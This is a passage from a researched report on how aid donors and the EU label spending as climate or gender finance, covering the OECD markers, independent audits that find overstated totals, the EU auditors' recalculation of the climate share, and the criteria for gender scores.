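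CARE's own estimates also involve a lot of judgement. After a typhoon struck the Philippines in 2013, Japan lent the country about $470 million and reported all of it as adaptation. The money helped the government pay for imports and repay debts. Japan's aid agency argued that this had freed up other funds for the disaster response, but nobody had tracked where those funds went. The reviewers wrote that it was impossible to determine how much had served adaptation, yet they accepted about $250 million of the loan as adaptation.

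### What happened when donors replied

Japan had reported $432 million for a bridge in Hanoi and an expressway in southern Vietnam as climate adaptation. When CARE asked about the projects in 2019, Japan's aid agency confirmed that neither had targeted adaptation but did not promise to correct the figures, according to Hattle and colleagues. These are probably the most certain errors in any of the studies, because the donor agreed.

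France's development agency lent $109 million to improve the finances of local governments in the Philippines and scored the loan 2 for adaptation. Hattle and colleagues concluded that France had overstated its adaptation finance by $93 million. After they published this, the agency told CARE that it doesn't use the scores to calculate amounts and had reported only $6.78 million to the UN, less than half of what the reviewers had been willing to accept. The score of 2 was still wrong, but France had not overstated the money. CARE removed the project from the study, which left 111 projects and lowered the total overstatement from 42 percent to 41 percent.

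The French case shows that it can be wrong to assume from a score in the OECD database that the donor counted the full cost. Weikmans and colleagues' total of $10.1 billion, for example, counts full costs, and most donors would have reported less to the UN.

In its updated press release, *Developed nations hugely exaggerate climate adaptation finance for Global South*, CARE applies the 41 percent to all adaptation finance and arrives at an overstatement of $20 billion over five years. The teams deliberately included the ten largest projects in each country, and a handful of those produced most of the excess. This is a good reason to expect a different result from other projects, though CARE sees "no reason to believe" there would be one.

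The reviewers could have been more certain if donors had cooperated. Japan's aid agency withheld documents for four large projects in Vietnam, and its German counterpart refused to share detailed documents for three projects in Ghana and Ethiopia. Donors sometimes complain that critics haven't seen the full file when they withheld it themselves.

### Do donors exaggerate on purpose?

The CARE teams found 13 times as much overstatement as understatement. Careless officials would make mistakes in both directions, so such a large imbalance suggests a cause other than carelessness. But the teams only looked at projects that donors had already labelled, which makes overstatement much easier to find.

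Michaelowa and Michaelowa tested the political explanation more directly. They used data on about 557,000 projects from 21 donors to see whether politics in the donor country predicted the use of the climate marker, after allowing for what each project was about. An extra percentage point of green party seats in parliament went with a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of projects carrying the marker, which was only 1.6 percent overall. Governments dominated by left-wing parties overtagged less than those dominated by right-wing parties.

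They interpret this to mean that voters who care about the environment reward governments for impressive climate figures, whereas governments that care about it themselves fund real climate projects. Some of the other results don't fit as well. Neither public concern about global warming, as measured in surveys, nor unemployment had a significant effect. Countries with more effective civil services overtagged less, which suggests that carelessness also plays a part. The models explain at most about 15 percent of the variation, and a correlation between countries can't show that any official raised a score under pressure.

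In a more recent case, Wood and Leng found in *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* that Australia's reported climate aid had grown since 2018 although its total aid had not. Rich countries have promised that climate finance will be "new and additional" to existing aid. *Assessing Australia's climate adaptation aid* (Devpolicy Blog, 2025) attributes the increase in adaptation aid to a rapid rise, starting abruptly in 2019, in the share of projects scored 1. Relabelling existing projects would produce this pattern, but so would redesigning projects to take account of the climate or screening them more thoroughly, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

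There is weaker evidence that political motives cause scoring errors than that thin project descriptions and counting projects at full cost do. Germanwatch lists politically motivated scoring as one possible reason for the errors it found, alongside hasty procedures and unclear definitions.

### Projects that donors failed to label

Undertagging gets much less attention, partly because most of the studies can't detect it. Weikmans and colleagues, Borst and colleagues, and the CARE teams all started from projects that donors had already labelled, so they would never have seen a flood defence with a score of 0.

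Michaelowa and Michaelowa searched the unlabelled projects too and found 12,238 linked to climate policy. Most of these were adaptation projects, which the marker didn't officially cover. But 3,254 were about mitigation, more than half of the mitigation projects they identified.

Most of these omissions probably arose because nobody had examined the projects, not because donors misjudged them. Donors had assigned any score to only about 130,000 of the 637,000 projects in the database. The paper's country-by-country percentages imply that about 2,700 of the 12,238 projects had received a 0 and that the field was empty for the rest.

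Whether donors labelled too many projects or too few depends on whether adaptation counts as climate-related. Donors marked 10,414 projects as climate-related. Michaelowa and Michaelowa identified about 6,100 that concerned mitigation, or about 16,600 including adaptation. These are counts of projects, so they don't show whether the financial totals were too high.

Donors can also undercount the money in projects they have labelled. In the CARE reviews, the EU understated its adaptation finance by $94 million in some projects and overstated it by $35 million in others. The Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Australia also understated more than they overstated, though by small amounts. Fixed coefficients probably explain some of this, since counting 40 percent of a project that is mostly about adaptation gives too low a figure.

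### Who checks the scores?

For most of the period these studies cover, hardly anyone outside the donor agencies checked the scores. In 2013 the OECD's staff wrote that they could review the scores in depth "only occasionally" and that quality depended on the donors' own checks. Some donors did check. Weikmans and colleagues cite a 2011 review of Swedish aid in which only half of the adaptation scores were correct. Reviews in Finland and Switzerland found similar levels of overtagging. These findings matter because they came from donors or reviewers they had hired, who had less reason than a campaigning charity to look for failures.

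The OECD's newer, partly automated checks should flag entries like the film festival. They are less likely to flag a bridge project whose description mentions resilience, and a donor could pass them by improving the description without changing the project. In 2025, Devpolicy Blog still described climate aid reporting to the OECD as neither audited nor policed.

It is too early to tell whether these checks have made the scores more accurate. Neumann-Noel (2022) points out in *Climate Aid Reporting* that most studies of adaptation scores are small and cover short periods. Even the large dataset that Borst and colleagues used ends in 2019.

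## How does the EU calculate its climate spending, and why did auditors reject the total?

The European Union adapted the Rio scores to measure climate spending across its whole budget, including domestic spending. In 2021 the European Commission, which runs the budget, reported that the EU had spent €216 billion on climate action in 2014–20. This was 20.1 percent of the budget, just above the 20 percent that EU leaders had promised. The European Court of Auditors concluded in *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) that the Commission had overstated the amount by at least €72 billion and that the climate share was probably about 13 percent.

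The auditors kept the Commission's formula and its three percentages. Their disagreement was almost entirely about which percentage should apply to each kind of spending.

### The formula

Officials multiply the cost of each activity by a coefficient of 0, 0.4 or 1, add up the results and divide by total spending:

climate share = sum of (cost × coefficient) ÷ total spending

The coefficients of 1, 0.4 and 0 correspond to the Rio scores of 2, 1 and 0. The Commission set out this scale in a 2011 budget paper. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission's main argument for the method is that it is easy to apply and creates little paperwork.

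Aid donors score one project at a time, but the EU applies coefficients at several levels. It tags individual projects in its transport and energy fund, standard categories called intervention fields in its regional funds, broad policy priorities in rural development, and whole budget lines in farm payments. A single decision about how to tag farm payments can therefore change the climate total by billions of euros.

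Suppose a region spends €100 million on three things. The last two columns show the result if the correct rate for home insulation were 10 or 70 percent.

| Activity | Cost (€m) | Coefficient | Counted (€m) | If 40% should be 10% (€m) | If 40% should be 70% (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar park | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Home insulation | 25 | 40% | 10 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Motorway | 65 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
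| Total | 100 | | 20 | 12.5 | 27.5 |

The region reports a climate share of 20 percent, but the real figure could be anywhere from 12.5 to 27.5 percent. A quarter of the budget has the middle coefficient, so an error of 30 points either way in that coefficient moves the climate share by 7.5 points. The possible error would be larger if more of the budget had the middle coefficient.

The same calculation is possible for the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's post-pandemic fund for national recovery plans. The European Court of Auditors, in *Green transition* (2024), put the fund's climate total at €275 billion out of €648 billion, or 42.5 percent, against a target of 37 percent. About 85 percent of the climate total came from activities counted in full and 15 percent from activities counted at 40 percent, which implies that the second group cost roughly €103 billion. Counting that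 group at 10 percent instead would lower the climate share to about 38 percent, while counting it at 70 percent would raise the share to about 47 percent.

The fund would meet its target in both cases, so the exact middle coefficient matters less here than in the invented region. Most of the total depends on whether the activities counted at 100 percent should be counted in full.

### From stated intention to expected effect

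In 2014–20 the Commission mostly followed the OECD and judged spending by its purpose, but for 2021–27 it switched to judging an activity by its expected effect. The Commission's reply to the auditors, *Réponses de la Commission européenne* (2022), explains the difference with the example of a cycle path. Under the old method, the path counted as climate spending if its purpose was to fight climate change, but not if its purpose was to encourage healthier lives. Under the new one, it gets the same coefficient either way, because it lets people cycle instead of driving.

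This should make the labels more consistent, because officials no longer have to guess what would have happened without the climate aim, and the wording of a project file can't change the result. But the "effect" is only what officials expect from that type of activity. They assign the coefficient before the path is built, and it stays the same if few drivers switch to cycling. Agence Europe reports a similar objection from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, which argued that the categories are too broad and that the EU should check afterwards what the spending achieved.

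The old system was less consistent than the Commission's description implies. In rural development, the Commission counted 100 percent of spending on restoring ecosystems as climate spending because it expected a large climate benefit, even though climate was not among the stated aims. The European Court of Auditors had found little evidence of that benefit in an earlier audit.

### Where the €72 billion comes from

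The auditors covered every programme that supplied more than 2 percent of the climate total. They compared the coefficients with academic research, the Commission's own evaluations, and projects they had already examined for other audits. Where the evidence didn't support a coefficient, they replaced it with a lower one from the same scale. The amounts below are from the European Court of Auditors' published breakdown.

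| Programme | Reported as climate spending (€bn) | Probable overstatement (€bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Rural development | 57.7 | 41.6 |
| Direct payments to farmers | 45.5 | 17.5 |
| Regional and cohesion funds | 50.9 | 0.7 |
| Connecting Europe Facility (transport and energy links) | 21.0 | 10.9 |
| Other, including research and the Social Fund | 40.9 | 1.8 |
| Total | 216.0 | 72.5 |

The total is a minimum, partly because the auditors did not assess €15 billion of the spending in the last group. They describe their figures as indicative because they had to use judgement to choose the new coefficients.

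The European Commission accepted that its method produces only a rough estimate but rejected the conclusion that its reporting was unreliable. It argued that the method should be judged by whether its assumptions are clear, reasonable and open to inspection. Most of the assumptions were open enough for the auditors to recalculate the total, but they are harder to defend as reasonable, especially in farming.

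### Farm payments

Agriculture accounted for about half of the reported climate spending and more than 80 percent of the overstatement. Yet EU farm emissions have not fallen since 2010. They might have risen without the spending, but modelling studies cited by the European Court of Auditors suggest that without direct payments, which support farmers' incomes, farmers would keep fewer cattle and EU farm emissions would be 2.5 to 4.2 percent lower. Higher emissions abroad would cancel out part of that reduction.

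The Commission counted most direct payments at an effective rate of 8 percent. Farmers who receive these payments can lose part of them for breaking rules on matters such as soil erosion and animal health. The Commission treated 20 percent of the money as relevant to climate, using that share as a stand-in for the size of the penalty, and then applied the 40 percent coefficient to it. At the resulting 8 percent rate, roughly €219 billion in payments counted as €17.5 billion of climate spending.

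The auditors replaced this with zero, partly because 8 percent is too small to count as a "moderate" contribution. This reason is not very convincing, because if 8 percent were accurate, rounding it down to zero would make the total less accurate. Their other reasons are better. Penalties were usually well below 20 percent, and many farmers got only a warning. Small farmers faced no penalties at all, and governments could write the rules to match what farmers already did. In any case, the size of a fine is a poor measure of how much a rule helps the climate.

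In rural development, the auditors rejected four large items:

| Type of spending | Reported (€bn) | Commission's coefficient | Auditors' coefficient | Overstatement (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms in mountains and other difficult areas | 16.1 | 100% | 0% | 16.1 |
| Environmental and climate schemes | 15.7 | 100% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Organic farming | 7.5 | 100% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Village services and local development | 11.6 | 40% | 0% | 11.6 |

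Payments to farms in difficult areas discourage farmers from abandoning land, which can reduce wildfires. The payments also keep livestock on land that might otherwise return to forest. Organic farming can cut emissions and improve soil, but its lower yields may cause farmers elsewhere to produce more.

The auditors' case against the last item is the easiest to check because they had looked at actual projects. In a sample of 17 projects for village services, ten were local roads and only two had a link to climate. The auditors also found only one climate-related project in each of two samples of local development projects, one of 78 projects and the other of 18.

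The auditors were more lenient about "greening", the part of direct payments that farmers receive for practices meant to help the environment. The Commission counted €28 billion of greening as climate spending, and the auditors accepted the whole amount because the law names climate among greening's aims. But an evaluation for the Commission had called the effect on emissions "highly uncertain, but probably low", and other studies found that greening changed farming practices on only 2 to 5 percent of farmland. Removing it would lower the climate share from 13 to about 11 percent. The auditors' estimate is therefore probably generous to the Commission if spending is judged by its effect instead of its intention.

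In its reply on agriculture, the European Commission mostly described its next farm policy, under which governments must reserve a quarter of direct payments for environmental schemes. It also agreed to base the coefficients on scientific evidence by June 2026. For 2021–27 it cut the coefficient for farms in difficult areas from 100 to 40 percent. But it now applies 40 percent to ordinary income support, which the European Court of Auditors called unrealistic.

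### Railways, power lines and biomass

The Connecting Europe Facility pays for transport and energy links between countries. The Commission counted all €15.3 billion of the facility's rail spending as climate spending. The European Court of Auditors would have counted 40 percent, which removes €9.2 billion from the total. Trains produce fewer emissions than most other transport, but building a railway releases carbon that those savings can take from five years to several decades to offset. The EU also counted similar railways at 40 percent in its regional funds.

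The auditors made the same change for power lines, which removed €1.7 billion. A power line can connect wind farms to the grid, but it also carries electricity from coal and gas, and renewable sources supplied only 37 percent of the electricity the EU used in 2020. The EU had counted similar lines at zero in its regional funds.

The European Commission replied that both kinds of project should count at 100 percent because they meet the criteria of the EU taxonomy, the EU's official list of sustainable economic activities. It also argued that countries can't replace fossil fuels with renewable electricity without the lines to carry it. The regional funds counted all railways at 40 percent, including some without electric trains, so the Commission concluded that any inconsistency meant the EU had reported too little climate spending.

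The Commission has a better case here than on farming. If the same kind of railway has different coefficients, at least one is wrong, but it isn't clear which. The 37 percent figure is also weak evidence, because it describes the electricity in the grid today, and a new line may be meant to connect future wind farms. Still, the Commission uses the taxonomy selectively. After an earlier audit, it had declined to build the taxonomy fully into its climate tracking, partly because it lacked the detailed information needed to apply it.

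The auditors found fewer problems in the regional funds, where the law had fixed the coefficients in advance. They did question biomass projects, which burn wood and other organic material for energy, and ports that might handle gas. Burning wood releases carbon immediately, while new trees can take decades to absorb it, so the climate benefit depends on where the wood comes from. For 2021–27 the Commission added more detailed intervention fields that separate biomass projects counted at 100 percent from those counted at 40 percent, and excluded port facilities for fossil fuels.

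None of these coefficients can be negative, so a road that increases traffic counts as zero, just like a library. France uses a scale that includes a score of −1, and in its 2020 report it classified 1.7 percent of its national budget as harmful to the environment. The auditors recommended that the Commission also report harmful spending, but the Commission refused. It said that EU programmes must now follow a rule to "do no significant harm", and that preventing damage is more useful than tracking it. But the rule does not exclude all harmful projects, and the auditors noted that governments could still use the recovery fund for some fossil fuel investments.

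### Money planned but not spent

Most of the €216 billion that the Commission described as spent was money the EU had planned to spend. According to the European Court of Auditors, the figures for farming and the regional funds, which make up about 71 percent of the climate total, came from plans. The figures for research and the Connecting Europe Facility were amounts the EU had committed to particular projects, and only the European Social Fund figure was for money already paid out.

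The difference can be large. When the auditors checked, between the end of 2020 and November 2021, rural development, the regional funds and the Connecting Europe Facility had spent between 41 and 68 percent of their budgets. Payments continue for several years after a budget period ends, so the final gap will be smaller. Projects that never go ahead will still inflate the total unless the Commission subtracts them. The auditors didn't include this inflation in their €72 billion.

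The Social Fund's climate figure grew from a planned €1.1 billion to €5.5 billion because national officials labelled far more projects than expected. But €1.5 billion of that was national governments' own money, which the Commission had mistakenly counted as EU spending.

The European Commission corrected the Social Fund error and agreed to report unused money in future. It said it had to mix plans, commitments and payments to publish an estimate every year. That is reasonable for a running estimate, but it doesn't justify calling the result spending.

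### How officials tagged research

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–20, is the closest of these cases to AI safety, because research may take years to have any effect and one project can serve several aims. The programme was supposed to devote 35 percent of its budget of about €77 billion to climate.

Officials could tag some of the Horizon 2020 money in advance because the Commission had written the research topics. In other competitions, researchers proposed their own subjects, so officials could tag the projects only after choosing the winners. The law fixed the coefficients for the regional funds but not for Horizon 2020, so the Commission could change the Horizon 2020 coefficients later.

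In 2018 officials reassessed topics and projects. According to the European Court of Auditors, this raised the programme's climate contribution for 2017 by 41 percent. The increase came from the reassessment, not from a larger research budget. A change of that size would raise a climate share from 25 percent to 35 percent.

The European Commission argued that it makes its figures more reliable by correcting them, up or down, as better information arrives. Examining a funded project should be more accurate than guessing from the title of a competition, so some of the increase may be climate research that officials had missed, much as aid donors left many climate projects unlabelled.

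But the auditors' checks suggest that officials were also too generous. The auditors examined 24 Horizon 2020 projects and found that nine had a weaker link to climate than their coefficients implied. They estimated the overstatement for these projects at about €0.3 billion, or 1 percent of the programme's climate total. They added only this amount to the €72 billion and did not assume that other projects had similar errors. The true overstatement is probably more than 1 percent, but the sample is too small to conclude that three eighths of all tagged research was wrongly tagged.

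The auditors also found ten air transport projects with similar descriptions and aims but different coefficients. An aircraft project could count as climate research if it might lead to lower fuel use, and officials may reasonably disagree about how likely that is. The switch to expected effects doesn't settle this, since the effect of unfinished research is largely a guess. In the recovery fund, the EU avoids the problem by giving research on climate action its own group of intervention fields, which count at 100 percent, so in practice officials judge research by its subject. These fields supply about 8 percent of the fund's climate total, or €22 billion.

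### The race to 35 percent

Horizon 2020 was behind its target for most of its duration. In mid-2017 the share was 27 percent. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, told the European Parliament that this was "not good news", according to *Commission says EU R&D programme will beat spending target*, in Research Professional News. He said he was trying to convince everyone that they had three years to fix it. The 41 percent reassessment followed in 2018. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that anyone changed the tags to meet the target.

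The Commission also attributed the shortfall to other priorities that had arisen, including cybersecurity, according to Research Professional News' *European Commission hints that successor programme's climate target could also be missed*.

Near the end of the programme, the Commission launched a €1 billion call for research on the European Green Deal, its plan to make the EU climate-neutral. The climate share had by then reached 31 percent, and the Commission expected it to finish above 35. Even if every project in the call counted in full, the call would add only 1.3 percentage points, because the whole programme was worth €77 billion. The rest of the increase must have come from other late projects or changes to the tags.

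The final share is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's climate total. The auditors' breakdown implies that the €216 billion included about €20 billion from Horizon 2020, which is only 26 percent of the programme's €77 billion budget. The two figures may have different cut-off dates or cover different parts of the programme.

Its successor, Horizon Europe, has the same 35 percent target. In a letter, EREF (2019), a federation of renewable energy producers, pointed out that the part of the programme for climate, energy and transport would receive only about 15 percent of the proposed budget. Even if all of that money counted towards the target, the Commission would have to make up the other 20 points by counting nearly a quarter of the remaining budget as climate research. EREF wanted the climate part to receive more money, and asked the Commission to be much clearer about how it classified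 projects.

The Commission planned to spend €38.8 billion of €95.5 billion on climate, or about 41 percent, exceeding the 35 percent target, according to *Allocation to climate aiming higher than R&D programme's 35 per cent target* in Research Professional News. This margin reduces the temptation to find extra climate projects at the end, provided that officials don't rely on generous tagging from the start to reach the planned figure.

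### Did the 20 percent target affect the tags?

The 20.1 percent share for 2014–20 was above the overall target by an even smaller margin, about €1 billion. Correcting the €1.5 billion mistake in the Social Fund was therefore enough on its own to bring the total down to roughly 20 percent.

The Connecting Europe Facility made a bigger difference. The Commission reassessed the facility's transport and energy projects using the more generous coefficients planned for 2021–27, which raised the amount it counted from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without this change, the EU's total would have been about €206 billion, or 19.2 percent, and it would have missed its target.

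These revisions were all upwards, as was the one for research. The European Commission says that it corrects errors in either direction, and that its latest data still put the share above 20 percent after it corrected the Social Fund figures. It may have had good technical reasons for each change, but it also proposed the target, chose many of the coefficients, and decided when to revise them. So its officials had much less reason to look for spending they had overcounted than for spending they had missed.

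However, the Commission admitted for years that Horizon 2020 was missing its target, and it now expects the EU to miss its biodiversity targets for 2026 and 2027, according to its budget pages. A target can also change what governments fund. The European Court of Auditors found that the 37 percent requirement had led Greece, Croatia, Portugal and Slovakia to include climate-related measures in their recovery plans.

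Not all of that spending was new, though. The four governments generally chose projects that were ready to start and included measures that other EU funds normally paid for or that had been waiting for money. The recovery fund may have let them build these projects sooner, but the climate total doesn't show how many would have gone ahead anyway.

### The recovery fund

The recovery fund uses the newer method based on expected effects. Its law lists 181 intervention fields, of which 64 have a coefficient of 40 or 100 percent. Governments propose a field for each measure, and the Commission checks their choice.

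The European Court of Auditors estimated that the fund's climate total was probably €34.5 billion too high. It again lowered the share of spending counted as climate spending from 100 to 40 percent for railways and power grids. For new energy-efficient buildings, it lowered the share from 40 percent to zero, because a new building doesn't save energy compared with no building. This is a little harsh if the alternative was a less efficient building, but governments can prevent less efficient buildings through building standards, without paying for the whole structure.

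Subtracting the €34.5 billion lowers the fund's climate share from 42.5 percent to about 37.1 percent, almost exactly the 37 percent minimum. Each country has to meet that minimum separately, so some that planned to spend only slightly more could fall short.

The auditors also checked 55 measures and parts of measures in the four countries, and concluded that the coefficients for 19 were not fully justified. Some were in the wrong intervention field. Slovakia had classified plans for tourism in two national parks as adaptation, which counts at 100 percent, while the auditors considered them tourism, which counts at zero. Croatia had classified a digital project for its water supply as water management, at 40 percent, while the auditors thought it was a government computer system. Slovakia had also given a climate coefficient to the salaries of people who managed the fund.

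Moving 12 of the 19 to more suitable fields removed at least €430 million. The new method stopped officials from relying on vague statements of intent, but they could still choose a generous category.

The Commission had tried to improve accuracy by letting governments split a measure into parts with different coefficients, which is close to the component costing that development banks use. But 44 percent of the fund's climate total came from unsplit measures. In the auditors' sample, ten of the 24 complete measures had no split, and all ten counted at 100 percent. At least seven of those ten included items with little connection to climate.

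For building renovations, only Croatia separated structural work from energy improvements. The other three countries counted both as climate spending, and the Commission had given them no instructions on when to split a measure.

The coefficient for renovations depends on a threshold. Energy efficiency work normally counts at 40 percent, but it counts in full if it cuts energy use by at least 30 percent. The Commission applied this threshold to the average for a whole measure, so a house that saves 10 percent can count in full if other houses save enough to bring the average up to 30 percent.

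In its replies, the European Commission (2024) referred the auditors to what it wrote about coefficients in 2022, so their disagreement about railways and power lines has changed little.

### The latest totals and a new audit

The reported figures have continued to rise. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) projected that the EU would devote €662 billion to climate in 2021–27, including its pandemic recovery money. That is 34 percent of the total, against a target of 30 percent. The Commission has begun to report mitigation and adaptation separately, which it had declined to do after an earlier audit because of the extra paperwork. But it still calculates its climate total using the coefficients for farm income support, railways and power lines that the auditors rejected. It still counts commitments, and for programmes that the Commission runs itself, each department estimates its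 own share.

In 2026 the auditors reported on the recovery fund again, this time on private home renovations, for which national plans set aside about €44 billion. They found serious problems with governments' reported energy savings, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges in its replies. Many of the figures came from energy performance certificates, which estimate a building's energy use instead of measuring it. Renovations expected to save at least 30 percent of energy count 100 percent as climate spending, and those expected savings probably come from the same kind of estimate.

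The Commission responded that any figure for energy saved is an estimate, because nobody can predict the weather or how residents will behave. It also said the law did not require governments to measure actual savings. Both points are fair, but reading meters in a sample of renovated homes would show whether the estimates were roughly right.

The costs are also estimates, which governments made when they wrote their plans. The EU pays governments when they reach agreed milestones, whatever the work costs. The Commission says the law "explicitly precludes Commission controls on actual costs". The deadline for reaching the milestones passed on 31 August 2026, but the fund's official climate share will still depend on what governments expected to spend.

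## What does gender budgeting require beyond a label?

Gender budgeting is supposed to change how a government decides what to fund, whereas an official can give a project a climate score without changing the project. The European Court of Auditors, in *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021), defines gender budgeting as applying gender mainstreaming at every level of the budget process. Gender mainstreaming means actively promoting equality between women and men in all policy areas, including those that seem to have little to do with it.

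Much of the work comes before anyone spends money. Officials study how the needs of women and men differ and estimate how a planned policy would affect each group. They set objectives and choose indicators to measure progress. Later they collect separate data for women and men to check the results.

Gender budgeting also covers taxes, which an expenditure marker leaves out. For example, if a country taxes couples jointly, the lower earner, usually the woman, can face a high tax rate on extra work.

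### The criteria for a gender score

Donors score aid projects for gender equality on the same scale of 0, 1 and 2 as for the Rio markers. According to the OECD's *Development Finance for Gender Equality*, this scale has existed since 1997 and DAC members must use it. In 2016 the DAC's gender network added recommended minimum criteria. To score 1 (significant objective), a project must meet all of these:

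- Staff have carried out a gender analysis, which examines differences in roles, resources and decision-making power.
- The findings have influenced the project's design, and the project follows a "do no harm" approach.
- The project has at least one explicit gender equality objective and at least one gender-specific indicator, or a firm commitment to add them.
- Data and indicators are broken down by sex where this makes sense.
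- The donor has committed to monitor and report the results for gender equality.

For a 2 (principal objective), gender equality must also be the project's main aim.

The criteria are harder to satisfy than a test of intentions, which anyone could pass by adding a sentence about helping women to a finished plan. A gender analysis takes work, and an indicator gives the donor something to report later. An outsider with the project file can check whether both exist without guessing what the donor would otherwise have funded, though their existence doesn't show that the analysis was any good.

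Under the OECD's (2025) handbook for the marker, a railway project scores 0 if staff carried out a gender analysis but planned nothing for women as a result. A metro line can score 1 if its designers include safe street lighting and set aside shop space for businesses owned by women. It isn't enough for half of the beneficiaries to be women, or to add "including women and girls" to the description.

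The timing of the analysis and scoring also matters. The European Commission's *Integrating Gender Equality in EU Actions* tells aid staff to carry out a gender analysis before the design phase if none exists. The OECD recommends using the marker as a "live tool" while staff can still make substantial changes. It also recommends that project managers assign the score, ideally with advice from gender experts, and that a separate unit check it.

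A Finnish project with Vietnam's weather service shows how this can work. The first phase included gender equality training but had no gender objective, so it scored 0. Finnish officials and meteorologists gradually added gender analyses, separate data for women and men, and a budget for gender activities. By the third phase, the project aimed to bring more women into the workforce and make sure forecasts reached women. That phase spent 12 percent of its budget on gender equality and scored 1. The first phase's score stayed at 0 because donors can't change scores retroactively.

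To meet similar criteria, the engineers on the €10 million robotics project from the opening section would have to study how the robot's learned software might fail before they settled on a design. They would also need an explicit safety objective and an indicator, such as how often the software fails in unfamiliar conditions. A promise to build "trustworthy" robots could not meet these criteria, but the €1 million of testing probably could if the engineers planned it from the start.

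The OECD's *DAC gender equality marker* states that the minimum criteria are not binding. The looser official rules, in the OECD's *Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2018), require an analysis of gender inequalities and specific measures in the project documents, but not an indicator or a commitment to monitor results.

The two documents also give conflicting examples, so a careful official could justify different scores for similar buildings. In the 2018 rules, a school construction project qualifies for the marker because it includes separate toilets for girls and boys. In the 2025 handbook, a sports facility with separate toilets scores 0 unless the project also helps girls take part in sport.

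### How a small component becomes a large total

The criteria set no minimum share of the budget for gender equality. For example, a Norwegian-funded programme for solar power stations in Guyana trains women to install solar panels, offers them paid apprenticeships, and measures how many find work within a year. These activities account for 1 percent of the budget, yet the OECD says the programme qualifies for a score of 1 and counts its whole cost as finance with gender equality objectives.

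The OECD defends counting whole projects because a simple method encourages donors to screen more of their aid. It gives the example of a $1.5 million school programme that includes $200,000 for girls' dormitories. Staff would report $1.5 million at score 1 if they scored the whole programme, or $200,000 at score 2 if they scored only the dormitories. The second figure is closer to what the donor spends on gender equality, but the OECD considers scoring only the dormitories the wrong way to use the marker.

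Elsewhere in the handbook, the OECD says a donor may decide that a score of 1 is not meaningful for a large project with only a small or unambitious gender component. A donor could therefore have given the Guyana programme a score of 0.

These choices affect most of the reported money. Focus 2030's *Which countries support gender equality in their Official Development Assistance?* (2024), which the organisation updated in March 2026, has the latest split between the scores:

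| Score | Average commitments per year, 2023–24 ($bn) | Share of aid covered by the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (principal) | 6.0 | 4.1% |
| 1 (significant) | 64.9 | 44.1% |
| 2 or 1 | 70.8 | 48.2% |

More than nine tenths of the total comes from projects in which gender equality is a secondary aim. If donors counted only 40 percent of those projects' value, using the EU's climate coefficient, the total would fall to about $32 billion. At 12 percent, the share in the Finnish project, it would be about $14 billion. Both percentages are illustrative, since nobody seems to know the true share. Donor Tracker, a website that analyses aid data, warns that totals combining both scores tend to give "an inflated impression" of donors' commitment.

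The OECD calculates these shares using only aid that donors have screened, so a donor could raise its share by leaving unpromising projects unscreened. The OECD considers this acceptable because DAC members screen most of their aid.

The two-year average also hides a recent fall. Aid with gender equality objectives dropped by 13 percent from 2023 to 2024, according to the OECD's *ODA for gender equality is plummeting* (2026), while total aid fell by 8.3 percent. Focus 2030 puts the drop in commitments at 15 percent but reports that payments rose by 16 percent. Commitments and payments can move in opposite directions because donors record a commitment in full when they make it and may pay it out over several years.

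Some donors also have targets for these scores. EU rules require every EU-funded aid project to score 1 or 2, according to the European Commission's *OECD DAC Gender Equality Policy Marker*. A 2021 French law required 75 percent of aid projects to score 1 or 2 by 2025, and 20 percent to score 2. In 2023–24, half of France's aid commitments by value scored 1 or 2, and 9 percent scored 2. Staff trying to meet such targets can add a small gender component to a large project and score the whole project 1, which the OECD's criteria allow.

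### Do the projects meet the criteria?

In *Are They Really Gender Equality Projects?*, Grabowski and Essick (2020) checked 72 projects for Oxfam, worth more than $6.28 billion in total. The projects came from seven donors, including the World Bank, which has its own gender labels. For each donor, the researchers looked for the largest gender-marked projects in sectors such as health, energy and emergency aid, skipping those without enough public documents.

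They turned the OECD's criteria for a score of 1 into seven questions and gave each project one point for every feature they found, even if it was mentioned only once. Only two projects had all seven features: a British fund for rural livelihoods in Myanmar and a World Bank project for rural women in Afghanistan. The average score was 3.8 out of 7.

| Feature | Projects that had it |
|---|---|
| Gender analysis available or mentioned | 72% |
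| Design takes account of gender differences | 79% |
| "Do no harm" approach | 21% |
| Gender equality objective | 57% |
| Gender-specific indicator | 54% |
| Data broken down by sex | 51% |
| Results for gender equality assessed, or a plan to do so | 47% |

Dropping the "do no harm" question would let at most 13 of the 72 projects pass, because only two had all seven features and another 11 had six. The question does lower the scores, and someone could argue that competent staff avoid harm without writing it down.

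A more serious problem is that the researchers could find no gender equality objective in about 43 percent of the projects. Those projects would have difficulty qualifying even under the looser official rules, which require documents to promote gender equality explicitly.

Donors had analysed gender differences more often than they had committed to measuring the results. This is consistent with staff treating the analysis as a step towards approval and then moving on, though one can't tell from the documents why the later steps were missing.

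Grabowski and Essick also judged that 17 projects had the wrong score. Fourteen had a 2 although gender equality wasn't their main aim, and three had a 1 although it was. This error rate isn't comparable with those for the Rio markers, because the researchers checked only whether gender equality was the main aim and so didn't count projects that scored 1 but deserved a 0.

The study has the same weakness as many checks of climate scores, because a missing document can look like a missing feature. Grabowski and Essick acknowledge this but argue that lack of transparency can't fully explain the results, since even the more open donors did poorly. It probably explains some of them, since the two donors with the highest transparency ratings, Britain's aid department and the World Bank, also had the highest average scores, at 70 percent of the OECD criteria. France's development agency was last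 on both, with an average score of 36 percent.

The study gives good reason to doubt that a score of 1 means a donor has followed the recommended process. But the researchers go too far in concluding that almost none of the projects should have carried a gender score, because documents were missing and the criteria are only recommendations. The sample was also small and favoured large projects, in which gender work may be easier to neglect.

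### The EU's category for unknown effects

The EU had no comparable scores for its whole budget when the European Court of Auditors examined gender budgeting in 2021. The audit covered five funding programmes, including farm payments, regional funds and student exchanges, which made up 66 percent of the 2014–20 budget. The auditors concluded that the European Commission had not met its commitments. It had given little attention to gender analysis, set few gender objectives and published little about the budget's effect on equality. The auditors called direct payments to farmers "gender-blind".

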